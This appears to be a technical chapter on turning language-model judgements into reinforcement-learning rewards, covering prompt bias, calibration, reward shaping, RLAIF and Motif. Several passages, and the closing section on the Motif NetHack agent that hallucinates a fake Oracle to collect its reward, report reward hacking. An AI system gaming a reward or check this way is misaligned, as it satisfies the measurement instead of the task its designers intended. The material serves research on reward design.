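Kwon and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which ten people each chose a negotiating style and labelled three negotiations, with a short explanation for each. One agent learned from a prompt with these labels and another from a prompt with "Yes" and "No" swapped. On a scale from 1 to 5, the users rated how well each agent matched their chosen style, giving 3.72 to the agent with the original labels and 1.56 to the other, so three examples were enough to reverse the agent's behaviour. However, a model's prior is probably weaker on what makes a negotiator polite or ambitious than on whether water damages a robot, because the former is partly a matter of taste.

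### Combining prompts with different demonstrations

One set of demonstrations may mislead the model where another would not, so Lee, Shin and colleagues (2024) combined several prompts in *LLM-Based Offline Learning for Embodied Agents via Consistency-Guided Reward Ensemble*. Their agent learned household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home, from about 8,000 recorded attempts, without acting in the home during training. The judge model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, gave each action a written score from −2 to 2.

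Household tasks are a good test of common sense because the right action often depends on the home. If the task is to water the plants, going to the balcony and going to the living room both sound reasonable, but the flowerpot is in only one of those places.

The language model scored every action under each of five prompts. One prompt contained only instructions, three contained different demonstrations, and one contained worked reasoning. The same action could get opposite scores under different prompts. In one example, the task was to eat fruit on the couch, and the only object listed as visible was a picture frame. The five prompts produced scores of 2, 1, −2, −2 and 2 for "grab apple". Under the scoring rules, −2 was correct because the agent cannot grab something it cannot see.

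Lee and colleagues combined the scores by majority vote, in three versions. The plain vote counted all five prompts. The object-checked vote left out any prompt under which the model failed a question about which visible objects mattered. The plan-checked vote asked the model whether the actions it had scored highest would complete the task together, and dropped those scores if the answer was no. A small network then learned to weight the three votes:

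$$\hat{r} = w_C\, r_C + w_S\, r_S + w_T\, r_T$$

Here r_C is the plain vote, r_S the object-checked vote and r_T the plan-checked vote. The weights are positive, add up to 1 and can differ from step to step. The network adjusts them so that the total reward for each recorded attempt is close to its known result (success or failure). The table shows how often the trained agent completed its task.

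| Reward | Detailed instructions | Abstract instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over three samples from one prompt | 43.2% | 40.8% |
| Plain vote over five prompts | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Object-checked vote | 52.0% | 45.6% |
| Plan-checked vote | 45.6% | 41.6% |
| Simple average of the three votes | 53.6% | 43.2% |
| Average weighted by known results | 66.4% | 57.6% |

Using different prompts instead of repeated samples from one prompt added 4 to 6 percentage points, though some of that gain may come from having five votes instead of three. Weights based on which attempts had succeeded added more, 13 to 14 points over a simple average. In a separate test with detailed instructions, success rose from 36.8% with one prompt to 50.4% with three, 66.4% with five and 69.6% with seven. The last two prompts, which differed from the others only in their demonstrations, added 3.2 points.

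Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, the reward always lies between the lowest and the highest of the three votes. If every prompt penalises going to the living room, no choice of weights can turn that penalty into a reward.

Lee and colleagues tested part of this problem by moving objects around the home. They kept the judge model's scores and refitted the weights to results relabelled for the new layout. The agent completed 60.0% of tasks with detailed instructions. Another agent, which learned from plain judgements of good, neutral and bad combined with the old task reward, completed 2.5%, down from 30.4% in the original home. That agent had no information about the new layout, and only eight of the 25 tasks were suitable for this test, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the weighting. The drop is still a reason for caution about using a judge model's expectations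 unchanged in a rearranged home.

### Order, repetition and common words

Examples in the prompt can shift the option probabilities in ways unrelated to their content. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-3 to classify short texts, for instance by labelling film reviews positive or negative. Changing only the order of four examples moved the 2.7-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Random guessing would score about 50%.

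They traced this instability to three tendencies. Majority-label bias favours the answer that appears most often in the examples. Recency bias favours answers near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh majority-label bias. After three positive examples and one final negative one, the model called nearly 90% of reviews negative. Common-token bias favours words that are frequent in the training text. In a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Neither using 16 examples nor using the largest GPT-3 reliably removed the variation.

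In a reward, such a bias adds up over an episode, as a preference for one label or position does. If the last demonstration is always "good", each step may receive slightly too much reward, and more training will not average out the error.

### Correcting the bias with an empty prompt

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The designer keeps the demonstrations but replaces the real case with something that has no content, such as "N/A". Any preference that remains must come from the prompt or from the model's habits. The correction divides each option's probability by its probability in the content-free prompt and rescales the results:

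$$q_i = \frac{p_i / c_i}{\sum_j p_j / c_j}$$

where p_i is the probability of option i for the real step, c_i is its probability in the content-free prompt and q_i is the corrected probability. To classify a text, it is enough to pick the largest value of p_i/c_i. A reward also needs the rescaling.

Suppose the content-free prompt gives "good" a probability of 0.7 and "bad" 0.3, and a real step gives 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the step's probabilities by the content-free ones gives 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or 0.86, for "good" and 0.4 ÷ 0.3, or 1.33, for "bad". These add up to 2.19, and dividing each by that sum gives corrected probabilities of 0.39 and 0.61. If "good" is worth 1 and "bad" −1, the correction turns a bonus of +0.20 into a penalty of about −0.22, because "good" was less likely for this step than for the content-free prompt.

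With two options, calibration subtracts the same amount, here 0.85, from the log-odds of every step. This shifts the threshold between reward and penalty but doesn't change how the steps rank. If the judge model ranks lifting the trapped key above leaving it alone, it will still rank it higher after calibration.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities over three content-free inputs and improved accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points. With four examples, the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic rose from 61.0% to 85.9%. There was little to gain where accuracy was already high, and on film reviews with eight examples accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.3%.

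The correction is unsafe for rewards in several situations because it assumes that a judge model should give each option equal probability when it knows nothing about a step. If most steps in the environment are harmless, a judge model that leans towards "good" may be right, and the correction would penalise ordinary behaviour.

The empty input may also carry meaning. In a task described in *Batch Calibration* (2023), the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the model leaned towards saying they matched, probably because the texts were identical. A reward prompt that compares the situation before and after an action could have the same problem. "Before: N/A. After: N/A." looks like an action that changed nothing, so the model might favour "bad", and the correction would then raise the reward for every real step.

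*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) reports that even a single "N/A" pushed GPT-J, an open language model, slightly towards positive answers, and that a longer string of "N/A" pushed it further. Random English words avoided this problem but missed biases tied to the vocabulary of a particular task. Random words taken from the task's own texts removed those biases better, provided there were enough of them. A reward designer should be careful about using the task's own words, however, because in the island environment "water" leans towards "bad", and the designer wants to use that association.

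Options with a low probability under the content-free prompt cause another problem. Suppose that prompt gives 0.58 to "good", 0.40 to "neutral" and 0.02 to "bad", and a real step gives 0.60, 0.34 and 0.06. The correction divides the probability of "bad" by 0.02, which multiplies a small and perhaps accidental difference by 50. The corrected probability of "bad" is 0.61, and the expected option value falls from 0.54 to −0.40.

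### Can examples overrule common sense?

Random labels contain no pattern to follow, so a model can ignore them without losing accuracy. Wei and colleagues ran a harder test in which they flipped the labels, calling every positive example negative and every negative example positive. They used 16 examples per class and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that followed the examples would therefore score well below 50%, while one that ignored them would keep its normal accuracy.

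The effect of flipping the labels depended on the model. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. It would have scored about 10% if it had followed the flipped labels perfectly. The accuracy of small models changed little, and that of the original GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override a prior. Kwon and colleagues used text-davinci-002 as their judge, which is consistent with how easily flipped labels reversed their agents' behaviour.

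Training a model to follow instructions can weaken its ability to follow flipped labels in the prompt. Google's PaLM reached an accuracy as low as 31% with flipped labels, which means it mostly followed them. Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction training, never scored below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes a remedy, further training on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols. The retrained models followed flipped labels better at every size, and on some datasets they followed them much more often than chance. But this requires training the judge model, which most reward designers hope to avoid.

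More recent evidence covers only small models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using up to eight examples. The instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly after eight correct examples. After eight examples with flipped labels, it gave the correct answer 47.4% of the time and the flipped answer 52.6%, which is close to chance. When the labels were flipped on news topics, which have four possible answers, 43.9% of its answers were correct, 20.8% followed the flipped labels, and the other 35% matched neither.

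Krishna Kumar concludes that examples cannot override the meaning of labels in models of this size, and cites a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. That rate is not evidence, because it has to be zero. It counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which always differ. The accuracy figures support a weaker conclusion, that eight flipped examples were enough to disrupt the model's usual judgement but too few to replace it. One flipped example lowered accuracy on film reviews by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the effect was still growing when the test stopped.

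A judge model in this halfway state is a poor source of reward for an agent. Its probabilities for "good" and "bad" may be nearly equal or change with small differences in wording, so the designer has replaced a wrong reward with a noisy one. The 2023 results suggest that a larger model would do better, but those models are several years old, and a designer who uses a current one should test it directly.

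Flipped labels also differ somewhat from the problem of a trapped key. In these experiments the model had to treat "positive" as if it meant negative, whereas in the trapped building "bad" keeps its usual meaning and only one fact about keys is different. That fact is probably easier to convey, especially if the prompt includes it explicitly, as the island robot's prompt included the fact that the robot was not waterproof. But the model also has to apply the exception to keys while judging doors and corridors as usual, and none of these experiments tested that.

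The designer can also replace the answer words. Wei and colleagues used "foo" and "bar" instead of "negative" and "positive", so that the models could learn what each word meant only from the examples. Large models lost very little accuracy, small ones lost much more, and some tasks worked only with the largest models. Neutral labels would avoid a conflict with the meaning of "good", but the examples would then have to convey the whole standard.

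### Choosing the demonstrations

These findings suggest a procedure, shown here for a robot in a building where lifting a key opens a trapdoor:

1. Write at least one demonstration for every option, and the same number for each. With "good", "neutral" and "bad", two of each makes six. An option that appears more often than the others will gain probability on every step.
2. Include the cases where the environment defies common sense, and give the reason in words, for example "bad, because lifting a key opens the trapdoor". Add a similar case with the ordinary answer, such as picking up a coin, so that the model does not learn that picking things up is always bad.
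3. Vary the order. With the demonstrations grouped by option, three arrangements are enough to put each option last once. The designer can average the three rewards, which triples the cost, or compare them on a sample of steps and keep a single order if the differences are small.
4. Try several content-free prompts, including one made of random words. If they show the same bias, calibration is reasonable. If they disagree, correcting with any one of them may add a new error.
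5. Keep some labelled steps out of the prompt for testing, including several that defy common sense.

The test cases should differ from the demonstrations in wording and detail, because models tend to copy the demonstrations. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 four examples of factual questions, 50.2% of its answers to new questions repeated one of the four example answers, although only 24.7% should have. A judge model that answers "bad" when the robot lifts a brass key may be repeating the demonstration about a brass key. A better test would use an iron key in another room and leave the trapdoor opening out of the description.

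## Adding the model's judgement to the task reward

Once the readout turns a judgement into a number, the designer must combine it with the task reward. The simplest way is to add it at every step, as Choi and colleagues did with the island robot. Potential-based shaping instead rewards the agent for the change in the judgement from one state to the next. Both methods can speed up learning, but only potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

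### A bonus at every step

With simple addition, the agent's reward at step t is:

$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t + w\, b_t$$

where r_t is the task reward, b_t is the number from the readout and w is a weight the designer chooses. Choi and colleagues in effect used a weight of 1.

Suppose a robot starts in a safe square and gets a bonus of 0.95 from the judge model for every step it spends in one. The goal is worth 10 and ends the episode, steps have no penalty, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the robot stays in safe squares forever, it earns 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 95. If it walks to a goal ten steps away, it earns about 8.2 in bonuses on the way and 9.1 for the goal, or 17.4 in total. The best policy is therefore to never reach the goal, however close it is, unless the goal is worth more than 95.

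The judge model is correct that the square is safe. The problem is that the agent receives the bonus for this same fact again at every step.

Real agents have exploited rewards of this kind. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small boat race with the same flaw. The boat earns a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise, so moving back and forth over one tile can earn it as much as completing laps.

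### Why the island robot still reached the goal

Choi and colleagues used the Island Navigation environment, which comes from the same set of gridworlds. Leike and colleagues give the agent a reward of −1 at every step and 50 at the goal, and end each episode after at most 100 steps. Choi and colleagues mention no change to these values.

The penalty for each step is 1, slightly more than the highest bonus of 0.95. The robot therefore receives −0.05 per step far from the water and loses more everywhere else. Pacing in the safest squares for a whole episode loses 5 points, while reaching the goal earns nearly 50. The simple bonus was therefore harmless, but only narrowly. With a weight of 2, pacing would have earned 0.9 per step, or 90 over 100 steps without discounting, giving the robot a reason to avoid the goal.

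The bonus also reduced the penalty for exploring far from the shore. Entering the water ends the episode, so before the robot has found the goal, it can lose less reward by walking into the water than by wandering for 100 steps and losing 100. The bonus cut that loss to 5 when the robot wandered far from the shore. This may explain part of the drop in water entries, alongside the direct penalty for getting wet.

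### Paying for the change in a score

Potential-based shaping comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the shaping bonus is:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains reward when it enters a state with a higher potential and loses that gain when it leaves. In an example from Klassen, each move has a reward of −1, and a move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A move forward earns 2 and a move back earns −1, for a total of 1, so the agent can accumulate reward by going back and forth. If the positions instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, without discounting, the forward move still earns 2 but the backward move earns −4. The round trip now totals −2, the same as two moves without any bonus.

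The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses are:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + [\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)]$$

Every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For an episode of T steps, only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

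If the potential at the end of the episode is zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀). If the episode never ends, γ^T shrinks towards zero and the sum approaches the same value. Either way, the shaping bonus changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Klassen points out that, because this holds for every policy, a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal.

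The table shows both methods applied to the robot in the safe square, with a potential of 0.95 in every safe square and 0 at the goal.

| Return from | Waiting forever | Walking to a goal ten steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0 | 9.14 |
| Simple addition | 95 | 17.35 |
| Potential-based shaping | −0.95 | 8.19 |

Under potential-based shaping, each step of waiting earns 0.99 × 0.95 − 0.95, or −0.0095, and these rewards add up to −0.95. Walking to the goal also earns 0.95 less than it would with the task reward alone, so the advantage of walking is still 9.14.

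*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any bonus without this form may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows something about the environment, such as the island robot's step cost.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. Suppose a designer multiplies the judge model's scores by 20, so that a safe square has a potential of 19 and a square beside the water has −6. The goal is beside the water, and an exit in a safe square ends the episode with no reward. If the program uses these potentials for the final squares, stepping from a safe square to the exit earns 0.99 × 19 − 19, or −0.19. Stepping to the goal instead earns 10 − 5.94 − 19, or −14.94, so the agent leaves by the exit. With both final potentials set to zero, the exit earns −19 and the goal earns −9, so the goal is better by 10, as it is under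 the task reward alone.

The bonus must also use the same discount factor as the agent. If the designer leaves γ out and pays the plain difference in scores, the bonus contains a leftover:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = [\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)] + (1 - \gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The last term is a bonus for being in a high-scoring state. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is only 1% of the score, but the agent receives it at every step.

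Finally, the score added when the agent enters a state must equal the score subtracted when it leaves. Restricted option probabilities from a frozen model satisfy this if the description of the state is the same both times. A judge model that samples a new chain of reasoning for each query may give the same state two different scores, and the difference stays in the agent's return. The program can avoid this by saving the score from one step and reusing it in the next, which also reduces the number of new queries to one per step.

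### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee doesn't cover how long an agent takes to find the best policy. A potential works best when it is close to the return the agent can expect from each state. Klassen notes that if the two were equal, the best return from every state would become zero and learning would be easy. For some common learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at the potential, so a wrong potential gives the agent wrong initial estimates that it needs experience to correct.

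Suppose holding a key has a potential of 5, but the key fits no door. Picking it up gives the agent a reward of 4.95 at once, while most of the offsetting penalty comes when it drops the key or the episode ends. Until the agent learns to expect that penalty, it will keep going back to the key. If the task reward is rare, training may end before the agent finds the route that leads to it.

The guarantee also prevents useful changes to the best policy. If the task reward doesn't penalise a shortcut through a flower bed, a judge model that rates the shortcut as bad can discourage the agent from taking it during training, but taking it remains the best policy. To change the final behaviour, the designer has to use a bonus without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct bonuses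 of this kind.

Potential-based shaping also needs a score for a state, whereas many prompts ask about an action. The designer can often rewrite the description, for instance from "The robot picked up the key" to "The robot is holding the key". If the judgement really is about the action, the designer needs the extended form from Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*:

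$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', a') - \Phi(s, a)$$

where a′ is the agent's next action. The bonuses now add up to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action. If the judge model scores lifting the key at 0.5 and turning away at −0.3, the agent's estimate for lifting ends up 0.5 too low and its estimate for turning away 0.3 too high. The agent must therefore add Φ(s, a) back to each estimate when it chooses an action. Without this correction, the advice would work in reverse.

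### LEARN's potential

LEARN, the network that Goyal and colleagues trained to compare an Atari agent's actions with an instruction, is an early example of potential-based shaping from option probabilities. Its potential is:

$$\phi(f_t) = p(\text{RELATED} \mid f_t) - p(\text{UNRELATED} \mid f_t)$$

This is the expected option value when the options are valued at 1 and −1. The agent's bonus is γφ(f_t) − φ(f_{t−1}), where f_t is the share of steps on which the agent has used each action so far.

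This potential depends only on the agent's past actions. Goyal and colleagues therefore extend the state to include a count of each action, and they prove that the best policy for the original task is still a best policy with the bonus. But two agents in the same place can have different potentials, so an agent that does not observe its own action counts cannot fully predict the bonus.

Besides counting successes during training, Goyal and colleagues tested the finished policies for 10,000 steps with no further learning. Agents trained with the bonus completed significantly more episodes than agents trained without it on eight of the 15 tasks, with no significant difference on the other seven. On average, they completed more than twice as many. Because the bonus does not change which policy is best, this improvement means the agents had come closer to that policy in the time available.

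On one task the bonus slowed learning significantly because the network misjudged which actions matched the instructions. For "go down the rope and to the bottom", LEARN's output correlated more strongly with the agent's use of the actions for moving right (0.56) and left (0.54) than with its use of the action for moving down (0.33). Goyal and colleagues found that the network was generally unreliable on instructions containing the word "jump", which appeared in two of the three descriptions of this task. Players usually jump while moving left or right, and people use the same word for all these moves.

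In a separate test on another task, they added random noise to the potential, with a standard deviation of up to 1.0 on a scale from −1 to 1. The bonus still helped with considerable noise. But random errors are easier to tolerate than the errors with the rope, because they differ from step to step and tend to average out.

### Inconsistent rankings

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, use a similar difference in scores to limit the effect of an unreliable judge model. They sample pairs of consecutive states and ask the model whether each move from the first state to the second was a good one. They then train a small network to give each state a score σ. According to the network, the probability that state b is better than state a is:

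$$P(b \succ a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sigma(b) - \sigma(a))}}$$

Suppose the model answers the same question several times and prefers b in a share c of its answers. For a single pair, the training error is smallest when this probability equals c, which gives:

$$\sigma(b) - \sigma(a) = \log\frac{c}{1 - c}$$

This is the log-odds readout, with repeated answers in place of option probabilities. The difference is 2.20 if the model picks b nine times out of ten, 0.41 if it picks b six times, and zero if it picks b five times. The agent's reward is σ(s_t) − σ(s_{t−1}), so a judge model whose answers split evenly produces no reward for that move. If the agent instead received the score itself, two states with equal scores could both give a high reward, and the agent could collect it by waiting.

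The experiments covered three grid worlds, NoLock, Lock and MultiLock, which have zero, one and two locked doors respectively. The table gives the share of 1,000 pairs that each judge model ranked correctly, followed by the share that the trained scores ranked correctly.

| Judge model | NoLock | Lock | MultiLock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69%, 77% | 54%, 55% | 58%, 66% |
| Mixtral | 76%, 89% | 65%, 74% | 60%, 66% |
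| Llama-3 70B | 93%, 98% | 89%, 97% | 90%, 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100%, 100% | 98%, 98% | 99%, 99% |

The scores were usually more accurate than the rankings, probably because the network learns from many similar pairs and some errors cancel out. Agents rewarded with score differences learned fastest and earned the most reward in the grid worlds when GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B gave one answer per pair. With Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, no agent learned to solve Lock or MultiLock, whether its reward was the score or the score difference.

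To test how much repeated questions could help, Lin and colleagues added random errors to correct rankings for MultiLock. With rankings that were 60% correct, using ten answers per pair instead of one raised the average return from 0 to nearly the best possible. Simple probability explains much of this gain. If each of ten answers is independently correct with probability 0.6, a majority vote is right 63% of the time, wrong 17% and tied 20%. A tie produces no reward, so the share of misleading pairs falls from 40% to 17%.

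They then asked Mixtral about each pair five times. The agent learned faster and earned higher returns when the score differences were based on five answers rather than one, with the largest improvement in Lock.

### When the judge is consistently wrong

Asking the judge model the same question repeatedly helps only if its errors vary from answer to answer. If it calls lifting a trapped key good in all ten answers, the score difference will be large and in the wrong direction, and a hundred answers would not correct it. The MultiLock test does not cover such consistent errors, because its random errors were independent by design.

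An experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, may show such an error. Hopper should learn to move forward without falling, so the prompt asked the judge model to compare the robot's speed in two states. When Mixtral or Llama-3 8B was the judge, agents trained on score differences did worse than agents trained on the scores themselves. Lin and colleagues suspect that these models rewarded moving faster instead of simply moving forward.

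The method also lacks the protection of potential-based shaping. It leaves out the discount factor and uses the score difference in place of the task reward, so nothing in the agent's reward corrects the judge model's errors. Because waiting earns zero, the method subtracts a small penalty at each step in almost all the environments to give the agent a reason to finish. The size of this penalty affected the results less with score differences than with direct scores, where many values prevented the agent from learning the task.

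A designer could combine the two ideas by using the learned scores as potentials and keeping the task reward. Inconsistent judgements would then have little effect, and consistent errors would not change which policy is best. Those errors could still lead the agent away from the goal for so long that it never collects the task reward that would correct them.

### Choosing and fading the weight

Under potential-based shaping, the weight affects only the speed of learning, because multiplying every potential by the same positive number gives another valid potential. For each task, Goyal and colleagues used the weight and language encoder that had worked best on the other 14 tasks.

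When the model's judgement is simply added to the task reward, its weight w can change the best policy. The robot in the safe square earns 95w by waiting, so it prefers a goal worth 10 only if w is below about 0.105. A weight that works in one environment may be too large in another with longer episodes or a smaller goal reward.

A sensible starting point is to scale the potentials to the size of the task's own returns. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 10 and the potentials range from −1 to 1, the bonus may be too small to guide the agent. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so a designer who uses them as potentials should set a minimum. Rescaling the potentials before training is safer than rescaling the bonuses during it. For instance, subtracting the average bonus from each step's bonus adds a fixed reward or penalty per step, which does not cancel over an episode.

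The designer can also fade the bonus out by reducing its weight to zero during training, so that the agent finishes on the task reward alone. But with simple addition, much of the training may already have taught the wrong behaviour. In the example of the robot in the safe square, if the weight falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 100,000 steps, waiting remains the better policy for the first 89,500. By then the robot may explore so little that it rarely tries the goal. Fading also removes any preference for safety that came only from the judge model.

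Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy without fading. A designer who still wants to fade the shaping bonus should change its weight only between episodes, so that the terms still cancel. If the agent learns repeatedly from stored steps, as a DQN does, the program should store the task reward and the judge model's score separately and combine them with the current weight each time it reuses a step. Otherwise, old steps keep bonuses calculated with old weights.

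### The cost of asking at every step

A run of 100,000 steps needs 100,000 judgements if the program queries the judge model at every step. At half a second each, they would take almost 14 hours. The island robot needed only four judgements, which the program could store and look up.

Caching the model's judgements means saving each description with its score and querying the model only for new descriptions. This also keeps each state's score constant, as potential-based shaping requires. The designer has to clear the cache after any change to the prompt or the judge model, or old and new scores will mix.

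Caching helps little when descriptions rarely repeat. A pole that leans by 0.137 radians at one step may lean by 0.138 at the next, and the program would score the two separately. Rounding both to 0.1 allows one score to be used for both, but it also removes small movements from the descriptions given to the judge model.

The program can also reduce queries by querying the model only at every tenth step and reusing the last score in between. The terms still cancel if the program later subtracts every score it has added, but the agent learns about a good move up to nine steps late. Lin and colleagues avoid queries during the agent's training by collecting rankings for 1,000 to 6,000 pairs beforehand. The small network then scores every state. This requires a simulator that can supply sample states in advance, and the network may be unreliable in states unlike those in the sample.

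## How option probabilities compare with other rewards made by AI models

Option probabilities usually require a query to the judge model for every new situation. Much of the research on rewards from AI models avoids this by training a small network on the judge's answers, as Lin and colleagues did. Other methods replace the judge model's output with program code or a known answer.

### Canonical and direct RLAIF

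Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested rewards with and without such a network. Their agent was the smallest version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. It learned to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful or harmless replies in a conversation. The usual method, which they call canonical RLAIF, has four steps:

1. The judge model receives a text and two possible responses, numbered 1 and 2.
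2. The program takes the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" and rescales them to add up to 1. It then swaps the responses, asks again and averages the two results.
3. The developers train a reward model on these labels, so that the difference between two responses' scores approaches the log-odds of the label, as in Lin and colleagues' method.
4. The reward model scores each response the agent writes, and the agent learns from the scores.

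Canonical RLAIF therefore also uses option probabilities, but they affect the agent's reward only through a second network. Direct RLAIF removes that network. The judge model rates each response from 1 to 10, and the program computes the expected score and rescales it to between −1 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, an expected score of 7.6 becomes a reward of 0.47.

Each figure in the table shows how often human annotators preferred the first model to the second. The starting model is the agent before reinforcement learning, and the small judge is the same size as the agent.

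| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical RLAIF, large judge, against starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against starting model | 73% | 64% |
| Canonical RLAIF, large judge, against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| Canonical RLAIF, small judge, against starting model | 68% | not tested |
| Direct RLAIF, small judge, against starting model | 74% | 66% |
| Direct against canonical RLAIF, both with small judge | 60% | not tested |

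Annotators liked agents trained on AI preferences about as much as agents trained on human preferences. They also rated replies one at a time for harmlessness, and judged 88% of the replies from canonical RLAIF harmless, compared with 76% from training on human feedback and 64% from the starting model.

The last row of the table is the most useful for choosing a reward, because both agents had a judge of the same size. Lee, Phatale and colleagues suggest that the direct method did better because training a second network, the reward model, to copy the judge may lose some of its judgement, and because the reward model may go stale. The reward model learns from responses the agent wrote before the agent's training began, so its scores become less reliable as the agent improves and its responses look less like those examples. Developers can retrain the reward model from time to time, but this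 is slow. A frozen judge that scores each response directly avoids this problem because it was never fitted to the agent's early responses.

The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations from a third, which is that scoring one response, as in direct RLAIF, may suit the task better than comparing two, as in canonical RLAIF.

The small judge agreed with human preferences on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large one. Canonical RLAIF worked almost as well with the small judge (68%) as with the large one (71%), and the difference was not statistically significant. A weak judge can evidently be useful if its errors are scattered. But its criteria for a good summary probably resemble the annotators', so the result is not evidence about tasks where common sense is misleading.

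Two prompting results complicate advice from earlier sections. Demonstrations helped in some cases and hurt in others. With detailed instructions, the large judge's choices matched people's on 77.4% of summary pairs without demonstrations and on 69.8% with eight. With basic instructions, two demonstrations raised agreement for harmless replies from 69.4% to 72.1%. Averaging the judgement over several sampled chains of reasoning makes the reward more graded, but it lowered agreement.

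Direct RLAIF also has to run the judge throughout training. Developers can use a larger judge with canonical RLAIF because they run it only once, to label the pairs.

### Motif and the game messages

Games take far more steps than conversations, so querying a large model at every step soon becomes impractical. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) therefore used a trained reward network in NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every time, collecting items and fighting monsters.

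NetHack shows a short message, such as "The door opens.", on about 10% to 20% of its screens. The researchers collected messages from games played by another agent while it learned to maximise the score. They showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and asked it to choose the first, the second or neither. The program took the choice from the model's written answer, not from option probabilities. A small network then learned to give the preferred messages higher scores.

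The agent's bonus for a message m is:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}} \quad \text{if } r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here r_φ(m) is the network's score, N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, and ε is a threshold that removes low and unreliable scores. With β set to 3, a message earns an eighth of its original reward the second time it appears and a twenty-seventh the third time. Repeating one message forever earns about 1.2 times as much as seeing it once. This discount limits loops such as picking up and dropping a key, although it lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

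An agent trained only on this bonus scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself. The score rewards going deeper, so the agent trained on it rushed down the stairs and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on the bonus killed more monsters and lived longer. Combining both rewards gave the highest score.

The bonus also helped when the task reward was sparse. In tasks that rewarded agents only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents never succeeded with the task reward alone but often did with the bonus. In the easier task of reaching the second level, the bonus sped up learning, but a simpler novelty bonus, which used no language model, led to a higher final success rate.

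Adding a sentence to the prompt changed the agent's style of play. Telling Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise their gold led to 106% more gold than a prompt with no guidance. Telling it to prefer combat led to 150% more kills, but telling it to prefer going down the dungeon led to only 17% more descents.

### The agent that hallucinated its goal

One NetHack task gives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down, and nothing otherwise. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. With the task reward and Motif's bonus together, the agent succeeded in about 30% of its games, but Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues watched it play and found that it almost never left the first level.

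The agent had learned to do the following:

1. It stays alive for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse. It now hallucinates, so monsters take on the appearance of other characters.
3. It finds another monster and avoids attacking it, even if the monster attacks first.
4. If the agent survives and the hallucination lasts long enough, the monster eventually looks like the Oracle. The environment checks only whether a nearby character appears to be the Oracle, so it declares the task complete and pays the reward.

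They call this *misalignment by composition*, meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to unwanted behaviour when combined. An agent trained on only the task reward never found the trick. An agent trained on only the bonus survived and fought much as a human player would, and had no reason to look for a false Oracle.

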